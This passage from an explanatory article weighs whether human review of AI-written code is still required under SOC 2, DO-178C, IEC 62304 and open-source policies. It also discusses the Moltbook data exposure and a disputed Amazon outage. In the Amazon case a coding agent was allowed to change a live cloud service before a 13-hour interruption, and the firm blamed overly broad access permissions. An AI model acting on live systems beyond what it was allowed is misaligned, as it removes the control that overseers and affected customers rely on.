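SOC 2 is an auditor's report that software companies show to their customers. Holkeri, whose employer sells tools for measuring engineering work, says SOC 2 requires approval but doesn't prescribe how to give it. Automated analysis, tests and release checks can be enough if they are deliberate and documented. He knows of companies that pass these audits even though people have never read some or most of their new code. But the auditor also checks whether a company follows its own stated controls. If a company has stated that a second engineer reviews every change, it has to follow that control or change it openly. Contracts with customers can create the same obligation.

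The aviation standard, DO-178C, is stricter. At its two most critical levels, the developer can't be the one who verifies that code meets its detailed requirements. The standard allows a tool to do the equivalent of a person's check, but if nobody verifies the tool's results, the company normally has to qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it works reliably for that purpose. This would be hard for a general language model whose mistakes are difficult to predict. A proof tool with a narrow, defined task is a better candidate, and a supplement to the standard, DO-333, covers formal methods such as proof.

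IEC 62304 requires manufacturers of medical software in its two higher-risk classes to set acceptance criteria for each unit, verify the unit and record the result. It doesn't require a second person to read the code, and an automated reviewer could provide some of the verification evidence. Manufacturers must also control changes through approved requests, and ISO 13485, the quality standard that usually accompanies IEC 62304, requires them to validate software used in the quality system. Replacing a human reviewer with an AI may therefore save reading time but add the work of proving that the AI is fit for the purpose.

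Volunteer projects have been writing rules specifically for AI. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. Human involvement can range from reading the code to answering questions about it, so these rules don't guarantee that somebody reads each line.

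### Incidents and restored approvals

A serious incident could make companies return to human review even if the rules let them skip it. One of the clearest incidents so far involved Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In February 2026 the security company Wiz reported that it could read the site's database, including about 1.5 million login tokens and 35,000 email addresses. The database lacked the rules that limit which records a visitor can see. Moltbook's founder had said that AI wrote the site and that he hadn't written any of the code himself. The technical cause is well established, but it is less certain that human review would have prevented the incident. A reviewer would have had to notice that rules were missing. An experienced reviewer might well have checked for them, and an automated checker could have too.

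The evidence about Amazon is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an Amazon cloud service was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access permissions, not the AI. It then required a colleague's review for access to live systems. In March the newspaper described an internal note that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and reported that less experienced engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed parts of that account and said none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

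The December case therefore supports limiting what an agent can do to a live system and requiring a second person's consent, but it doesn't show that an unread diff caused an outage. Some of the firms that Chen and Stratton studied also tightened their approval rules after outages, but that doesn't establish that AI-written code caused the outages.

To test whether a reviewer would have caught the fault, investigators could mix the faulty change with harmless ones and give them all to engineers who don't know that an incident occurred. If most of the engineers miss the fault, requiring another approval probably won't prevent the next one. If engineers given an hour find it but those given five minutes miss it, the company needs to give its reviewers more time or fewer changes.
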